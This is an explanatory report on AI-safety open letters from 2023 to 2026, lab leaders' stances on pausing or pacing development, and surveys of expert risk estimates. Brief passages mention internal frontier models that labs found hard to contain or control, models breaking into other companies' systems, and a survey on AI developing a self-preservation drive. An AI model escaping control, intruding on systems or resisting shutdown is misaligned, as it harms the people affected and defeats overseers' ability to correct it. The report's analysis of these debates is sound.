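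In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger request, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and controllably. The statement has collected 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

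The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and neither did any visible number of lab employees. The proposed ban had no end date. Several labs were openly trying to build superintelligence, so any of their employees who signed would have been asking governments to outlaw their company's goal.

This fits an older pattern. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that both leaders of AI labs and sceptics such as LeCun had agreed to the Asilomar AI Principles, a general code from 2017. The lab leaders also signed the extinction statement, but hardly any signed the pause letter, which was the first of these documents that would have required them to stop doing something.

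### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces the full text of the 28 July 2026 statement, which is a few sentences long. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

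They asked only that the US government back international work on technical and political tools for controlling how fast automated AI development advances.

Signatories had to prove they worked at an AI company, but they could keep their names off the public list. A copy of the list saved on GitHub on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Notebookcheck found 1,293 names two days later, and Willison gave 1,324 in early August.

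Amodei, Kaplan, Olah, Jack Clark and Benjamin Mann, all Anthropic co-founders, signed. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, and so did Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google. Sutskever, by then at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, signed within two days. Altman and Hassabis were not on the list at publication. Mowshowitz said Musk's xAI was the one company conspicuously missing.

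Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so an OpenAI employee who signed was not going against the company. Meta employees had less support from their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

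The statement has little in common with the pause letter beyond the worry behind it.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | All AI labs, or governments if the labs do not | The US government |
| What they should do | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Support work on tools for pacing automated AI development |
| When | Immediately, for at least six months | No date |
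| Cost to a lab if it happens | Its largest training runs | Nothing, until somebody uses the tools |
| Who could sign | Anyone | Employees of AI companies |

The signatories did not say what the tools would be. Mowshowitz relays the policy researcher Tim Fist's suggestion to start with more expertise inside government, more transparency from the labs and better enforcement of chip export controls. He also points to research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on checking what a lab's chips have been used for.

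One of its findings is that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced bit for bit if the lab reports enough detail about how it ran them. An inspector could then rerun a few of the calculations a lab had declared and check whether the numbers matched. This could expose a lab that had disguised a training run as ordinary customer use, but it would not reveal undeclared chips.

### Objections to the statement

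Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." This criticism is unfair to most of them, since an engineer cannot halt a training run. Amodei could halt one, but the signatories answered, as Pichai had in 2023, that a lab gains little by stopping alone.

John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, signed but partly agreed with the critics. In his public comment, he said he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

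State lawmakers made the same demand more forcefully in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They had led work on what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. They called on all the frontier labs to agree "immediately" on a framework for pacing, and to work together until safety research had clearly overtaken the race for capability. Their appeal is closer to the pause letter than to the employees' statement, because they addressed the labs and wanted immediate action.

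The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signatories had asked for an international effort for this reason, but they did not explain how it would get China to join. Critics also suspected that large labs wanted to protect themselves from competitors. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive".

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was far too mild. He objected to its opening claim that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". According to him, experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

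He also thought the public would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to refer to models that sometimes break into other companies' systems, while many signatories would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He wanted the statement to say that society might need the option to *stop* before automated research ran out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording. He thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories, and that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. Hendrycks had made a similar tradeoff with the extinction statement, with a similar drawback. The list doesn't show how many of the 1,134 signatories fear extinction and how many fear hackers.

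One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the statement would achieve anything. The reader argued that an employees' letter works when it puts pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed that letter and threatened to leave. The 2026 signatories made no such threat and were addressing a government that disliked international rules on AI. But another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that public signals from credible people give officials cover to act.

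The signatories were also a small minority of the labs' employees. Andrew Trask divided each lab's first-day signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The LinkedIn totals include recruiters and salespeople, whom the organisers may not have reached in the first few hours. Mowshowitz thought that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

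### Resignations and doubts inside the labs

Two of the more than a thousand signatories had left their companies by early October. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

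On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

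Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which the Hugging Face breach had already shown. It said it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

"Many" is less precise than a list of names, but employees who want training to stop have gone well beyond the July statement, which contained no call for even a slowdown.

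### Why so many more signed in 2026

New evidence clearly influenced some of them. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find. The Hugging Face breach had become public only days before. It may have won over undecided people, but the organisers had presumably been working for longer, since they already had OpenAI's help with the wording.

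The request was also much easier to accept than a pause. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy and opposed stopping called the letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own.

Very few lab employees signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which called for a ban, even though they had two and a half more years of evidence than in March 2023. But an easy request cannot fully explain the larger number of signatures in 2026, since the extinction statement made no request and still drew only about sixty lab employees.

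Part of that gap arose because the Center for AI Safety sought experts and public figures, while the 2026 organisers sought employees. The labs have also grown a great deal. OpenAI had a few hundred employees in May 2023, so its 15 signatories were perhaps 3% or 4% of the company, about the same share as signed in July 2026. The rise from 15 signatories to 330 is therefore weak evidence that the average OpenAI employee has become more worried.

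The number of signatures can rise without anyone changing their opinion, because some people feel safe signing only after others have. Suppose ten colleagues privately support a statement. The first will sign regardless, the second will sign once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up signing. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first signs, even though all ten still support the statement. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in 1978.

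In 2026 the organisers put chief scientists and co-founders at the top of the list, so nobody lower on the list had to be the first to sign. Schulman said he signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that AI companies might need to coordinate. Almost a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous, so some people at the labs still thought signing publicly was risky, even with two companies' approval.

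The labs had also hired some of the people who were worried in 2023. Micah Carroll and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov signed the pause letter as doctoral students. By 2026 Carroll was working on misalignment at OpenAI and Krasheninnikov was at Anthropic. Dragan and Dawn Song, who is now a vice president at Meta, signed the extinction statement as Berkeley professors.

Some worried employees also moved between labs. Six people, including Leike, signed the extinction statement while at OpenAI or DeepMind and appeared on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees. This may help explain why Anthropic supplied nearly half of the signatures despite being the smallest of the three companies in Trask's count. Another possible reason is that its chief executive had also signed, while Altman and Hassabis had not.

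Career advisers did not urge everyone who cared about safety to join the labs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) said "it's complicated" and expressed more concern about such jobs than its first version had a year earlier.

Hiring does not explain the signatures of people who already worked at the labs in 2023. Amodei, Kaplan and Olah ran Anthropic that year, and they signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. They therefore had these fears well before they signed the July 2026 statement, and they may have signed it simply because it required nothing of Anthropic. But six weeks later Amodei called for an actual slowdown, so the easy wording was not his only reason.

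## What the responses had in common, where they differed, and what could explain them

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei have all put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 25%. Bengio signed the pause letter, Hinton called a pause unrealistic, and Amodei ran a company that a pause would have restricted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects these estimates second-hand, and warns that many experts give no time frame and mean different things by "doom". Even so, how much risk people saw seems to be a poor guide to whether they wanted a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, put the chance above 95% but refused to sign the letter.

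People usually explain the responses by sincere disagreement, self-interest, a race that no lab could leave, or the kind of person who starts an AI lab. Sincere disagreement accounts for much of what people outside the labs said. The other three are harder to separate inside the labs, but the race explains less than lab leaders suggested.

### The responses side by side

Hassabis and Amodei gave their reasons years later, so their entries in the second column are recollections.

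| Who | Main claim about the pause or the risk | Stake in 2023 | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Wrong remedy: the letter lacked technical detail | Ran OpenAI | Backed slower development in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Unworkable remedy: nobody could monitor a pause or make others join | Ran Google DeepMind | Backed slower development in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Wrong remedy for 2023: too little to learn from the models of the time | Ran Anthropic | Called for slower development in 2026, still opposes a halt |
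| Elon Musk | Asked for the pause | Was starting xAI | Backed slower development in 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Risk far off and easy to control | Worked for Meta | No |
| Andrew Ng | Risk far off, later almost no risk | Ran AI businesses | No |
| Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and co-authors | Distraction from present harms | Careers spent studying those harms | No |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Distraction from present harms | Academic reputation | Partly: more worried about criminals, still against restricting access |
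| Geoffrey Hinton | Unworkable remedy: rivals and China would not stop | Had just left Google | Signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Wrong remedy: far too weak | Co-founded a nonprofit that warns about AI | No |

Hardly anyone in 2023 said there was no risk, and even the sceptics wanted more safety research. Most people also proposed remedies that somebody else would have to carry out. Altman and Pichai wanted governments to act, the ethics researchers wanted laws for companies, and Hinton wanted companies to spend far more on safety. Most signatories of the pause letter were also asking others to act, since they had no large training runs of their own to stop.

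The lab leaders in the table changed their positions more than their critics did. The leaders may have learned more, because they could see unreleased models, or they may have had more reasons to change.

### What each explanation predicts

One possible explanation is that people sincerely disagreed because they weighed uncertain evidence differently. Another is that self-interest, such as money, status or a career, shaped what they said or believed.

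According to the race explanation, lab leaders would prefer to slow down but cannot do so alone. Struckman and Kupiec recount that Max Tegmark called this competitive pressure "Moloch", after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Benjamin Kuipers told them that the companies feared a "winner-take-all competition".

People who think nobody should build powerful AI rarely found companies to build it. Because of this selection effect, most lab leaders would believe that building it is justified even if money had no influence on them.

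The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations in some cases.

| Explanation | People with no commercial stake | People who change employer | Leaders offered a rule that binds every lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere disagreement | Disagree widely | Keep their views | Accept it if they think the risk is serious and the rule would help |
| Self-interest | Are readier to support limits on labs | Move towards the new employer's interest | Resist it if it costs them more than their rivals |
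| Race | Support a slowdown that binds everyone | Speak more freely after leaving a lab | Welcome it |
| Selection | Hold a wider range of views than lab leaders | Keep their views, which explain the move | Accept slower building but not a halt |

Critics have used "self-interest" to explain opposite behaviour, saying that companies played down the danger to avoid regulation and also that they played it up for publicity. An explanation that covers both cannot be proved wrong, so the table uses the simplest version, in which companies resist whatever costs them money.

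### Motivated reasoning

Self-interest can influence what people believe without making them lie. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory and the evidence for reasons to believe it, but can reach it only if they find reasons that would persuade an impartial observer. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and people who do it feel objective.

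Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1995. They gave pairs of students the same file from a lawsuit over a road accident and assigned one student to each side. The students earned extra money for correctly guessing what a judge would award, but those on the plaintiff's side still guessed higher. About 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When students learned which side they were on only after reading the file, their guesses were closer together, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle.

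A stake in the outcome seems to influence people's views in large part while they are reading the evidence, so it matters whether a lab leader formed his view of AI before or after he had a company to protect.

Several things would count as evidence of motivated reasoning about the pause:

- A person demands more of an unwelcome argument than of an equally good welcome one.
- A person's view changes when the stake changes, without any new evidence.
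- A person's reasons fail one after another, but the conclusion stays the same.
- People with a stake read the same evidence differently from similar people without one.

A conclusion that happens to suit the speaker is not enough, because an impartial person might reach it too.

Altman is a fairly good example of unequal standards. He criticised the letter for not specifying where a pause was needed, but OpenAI had not defined the "critical junctures" at which it thought a coordinated slowdown would probably be important. As AI mastered harder tasks, LeCun replaced his examples of what was easy for machines but kept his conclusion. Supporters of the pause did similar things. Tegmark's institute had mainly hoped that the labs would coordinate during a pause, but he later said he had never expected an immediate one. None of this is proof, since people also revise their reasons honestly.

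### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

Researchers outside the companies also disagreed with one another in 2023, which suggests that self-interest was not the main cause of disagreement. Hinton, Bengio, Bender and Narayanan held four quite different positions, though none of them had a company to protect. Academics can have other stakes, such as reputation and research funding, but these did not all favor the same position.

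Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give a much broader picture in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, they surveyed researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people they contacted. Some respondents had a stake in the subject because they worked for AI companies.

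Each respondent who was asked about extinction saw one of three questions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the rest of the wording differed.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
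| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

These numbers are not very reliable forecasts. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. But the group asked only about losing control gave a median twice as high as the group asked the broader question. The respondents also expected AI to need 27 years to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but it solved famous open problems within three years.

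The surveys are better evidence of what researchers believed. In 2022, before ChatGPT and both documents, the median answers to the two questions about extinction without a time limit were also 5% and 10%. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, but the median estimates of extinction risk did not rise. The warnings of spring 2023 apparently did little to change those risk estimates, though the 2022 sample came from only two conferences.

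Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, telling them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". Under that assumption, no lab or country could fall behind its rivals by slowing down.

| Preferred change over the next five years | Somewhat | Much | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 29.9% | 4.8% | 34.7% |
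| Faster | 22.8% | 15.6% | 38.4% |

The other 26.9% preferred the current speed. Many researchers therefore did not want a slowdown even if everyone joined it. This is strong evidence that researchers in general disagreed about more than coordination, though lab leaders might have answered differently.

Concern about extinction did not seem to displace other concerns. When surveyed researchers rated eleven possible problems, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

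### Field's study of why experts disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined what might explain such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that developers could simply turn off a misbehaving system. People who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. The two groups also disagreed about how soon anyone should build AGI.

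The table gives average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
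| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If commercial interest made people dismissive, industry staff should agree with these statements more than academics do. They agreed more with two and less with three. The percentages Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, which would mean only 14 in industry and 8 in safety research. With so few people, a gap of 0.3 points between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. Many of the industry staff also probably did not work at a leading lab.

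The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, at about 1.7 points for the first statement. Selection is the obvious explanation, because people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up safety research. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also attended the same fellowship in Cambridge.

Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. Only 21% of respondents had good or fairly good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the usual reply to LeCun's argument about motives. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that rating. The correlation may also arise because worried people read more about the subject.

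Field's own experiment counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read more. Participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and then rated the statements again, but their ratings hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a very weak test, but the effect would probably have been bigger if ignorance of the arguments were the main problem. Also, 77% of respondents already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

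Both surveys are old by the standards of the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is newer, but it covers only people who chose to attend a Harvard event about extinction. Their median answer to a question adapted from Grace and colleagues was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. AI had advanced a great deal in between, but a gap that large is probably due mostly to selection. Such an audience, like the signatories of an open letter, is therefore a poor guide to expert opinion.

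### People who changed employers

Hinton is the clearest case of someone who spoke more freely after leaving a lab. His job had limited what he said, but he continued to doubt a pause after he left, calling it unrealistic.

LeCun's views survived his departure from Meta too, but his new company depends on them, so he took his stake with him.

Others joined labs. Micah Carroll and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov signed the pause letter as students and the 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" as lab employees. Being paid by a lab evidently did not convince them that the worry was foolish, but it may have changed their minds about the remedy, since the 2026 statement required nothing of their employers.

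Daniel Kokotajlo went furthest against his own interest by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers. But few people face such a choice in public, and the known cases are not typical, because a list of them would leave out a researcher who joined a lab and gradually stopped worrying.

### Founders who feared what they were building

Some of the people most worried about AI founded companies that build it. Altman warned about superhuman machines in 2015, before OpenAI had a product to protect, so his fear is hard to explain as motivated reasoning. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati signed the extinction statement as OpenAI executives and later started their own labs.

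The founders usually worried about a particular competitor. OpenAI (2025) recounts in its counterclaims against Musk that he, Altman and others met for dinner in July 2015 to discuss whether a new project could compete with DeepMind. When Musk wanted initial control of a for-profit version of OpenAI two years later, Sutskever objected in an email that the company's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk could become the dictator. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI, so the older labs had more rivals.

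A simple model shows how selection could produce this without greed. Suppose 100 people consider founding a lab, and another lab would make the world slightly worse, with a value of −1. None of them knows this value, so each estimates it honestly, with random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About 16 of them will sincerely but wrongly estimate a value above zero and found a lab. Their estimates will average about +0.5.

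The model's conclusion that another lab is harmful is also one of its assumptions, and the founders dispute it. But the model still shows why the founders' sincerity is little reassurance. The 84 people who decided against starting a lab do not run one, so nobody asks them to reply to an open letter.

Musk's case fits self-interest better. OpenAI alleges that he incorporated xAI in March 2023, days before he publicly backed the pause, and recruited researchers in the months before he announced the company on 12 July. According to the filing, his lawyer also demanded confidential OpenAI documents a few weeks after the letter, without mentioning the new competitor. OpenAI was suing Musk and worded its filing to hurt him ("clandestine", "noisily"), but anyone can check the incorporation date. If it is right, the letter's failure cannot have been his reason for founding xAI, though he may still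 have feared AI.

### The leaders who changed their minds in 2026

The leaders of rival labs agreed within days of one another in September 2026 that development should slow down. The race explanation fits this fairly well, since a leader who feels trapped in the race would be expected to speak up once others do. The leaders also had new evidence, especially the Hugging Face breach and the rapid progress of that summer.

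Competition law was a real obstacle to a joint slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Scripps News nine days after Amodei's essay, describes an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. The suit is only an accusation, but it shows that companies had reason to worry about competition law.

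Still, competition never completely forced the labs to keep going. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that in theory they could slow down at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training in 2026 without waiting for a joint agreement. OpenAI and Google had also opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if competition was all that kept them from being more cautious, because the bill would have bound their rivals too.

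Self-interest does not easily explain Musk's support for the slowdown in September 2026. A freeze should appeal to the leading company and not to those behind it, and his company was behind. However, he gave up nothing by supporting the slowdown in a post. ABC News also reported that OpenAI was putting off its stock market listing for the year while it continued its safety work. The delay could be expensive, although companies often have financial reasons to wait as well.

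Selection best explains why the founders still thought after the breach that they should build, though more slowly. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Amodei still considered a pause undesirable, but wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

### Why a convenient argument can be right

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman defended the company's move away from being a pure nonprofit by testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This argument served his interests as head of the company.

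But Musk, who was suing over that move, had once said something similar. OpenAI quotes him as writing in 2017 that the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now", and as saying around the time he left that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. Musk had his own reasons for wanting a for-profit company then, since he hoped to control it. Because he was on the other side of the argument by 2026, his earlier statements are useful support for Altman's claim about money, but they do not show that this structure was the *only* solution.

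The same method works for the pause. Pichai's claim that a pause would not work without governments suited Google, which is a good reason to look for independent support. Hinton, who had left Google, also thought that competing companies would not stop by themselves, and the logic of the two-lab race supports them both. Google's decision not to propose a mutual pause has much less independent support.

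Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that Musk testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, then agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit companies. His hypocrisy casts serious doubt on how firmly he held the principle, but profit could still make AI companies careless.

### What signatures and private messages reveal

Public statements are weak evidence of private belief because people with different beliefs often have reasons to say the same thing. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an executive does or does not fear extinction. Suppose also that 80% of executives who fear it would sign a one-sentence warning, and that 50% of those who do not would sign for the sake of their reputation. After seeing a signature, the observer should raise the probability of real fear from 50% to

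0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%.

If a signature would commit the company to stop training, perhaps only 30% of the fearful executives and 3% of the others would sign. A signature would then raise the probability that an executive is fearful to 0.30 ÷ 0.33, or about 91%. A refusal would lower it only to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.97), or about 42%, because most fearful executives would refuse too. These percentages are invented, but when a request demands a lot of the signer, signing is usually stronger evidence than refusing. Altman's refusal to sign the pause letter in March 2023 was weak evidence that he did not fear extinction, and his signature on the extinction statement in May was also weak evidence that he did.

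Private messages can help explain the responses. On 18 February 2023, about a month before the date on the pause letter, Altman texted Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake", and Altman replied, "i agree with that". Altman also wrote that OpenAI had kept Google and everyone else from a path to "unilateral control over AGI", and that he believed he and Musk both considered preventing such control critical. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the exchange, which became public through the lawsuit.

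Altman was not writing for investors or the press, so these messages are better evidence of his beliefs than a signature. They are not conclusive, because he was trying to calm a powerful critic whom he had just called his hero, and agreeing was the easiest thing to do. They are also more about who should control AI than about whether to stop building it.

The trial produced sworn testimony about the pause letter. Musk accurately described the letter as non-binding, which is why we can learn little from his signature.

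The court did not examine whether either man believed his warnings about extinction. Seetharaman, Bensinger and Cai (2026), in *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'*, report that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo wanted to present expert testimony on the subject, telling the judge, "We all could die." She called it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks, and did not allow the testimony. She also said the case was not about the safety risks of AI. The jury later sided with OpenAI, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.
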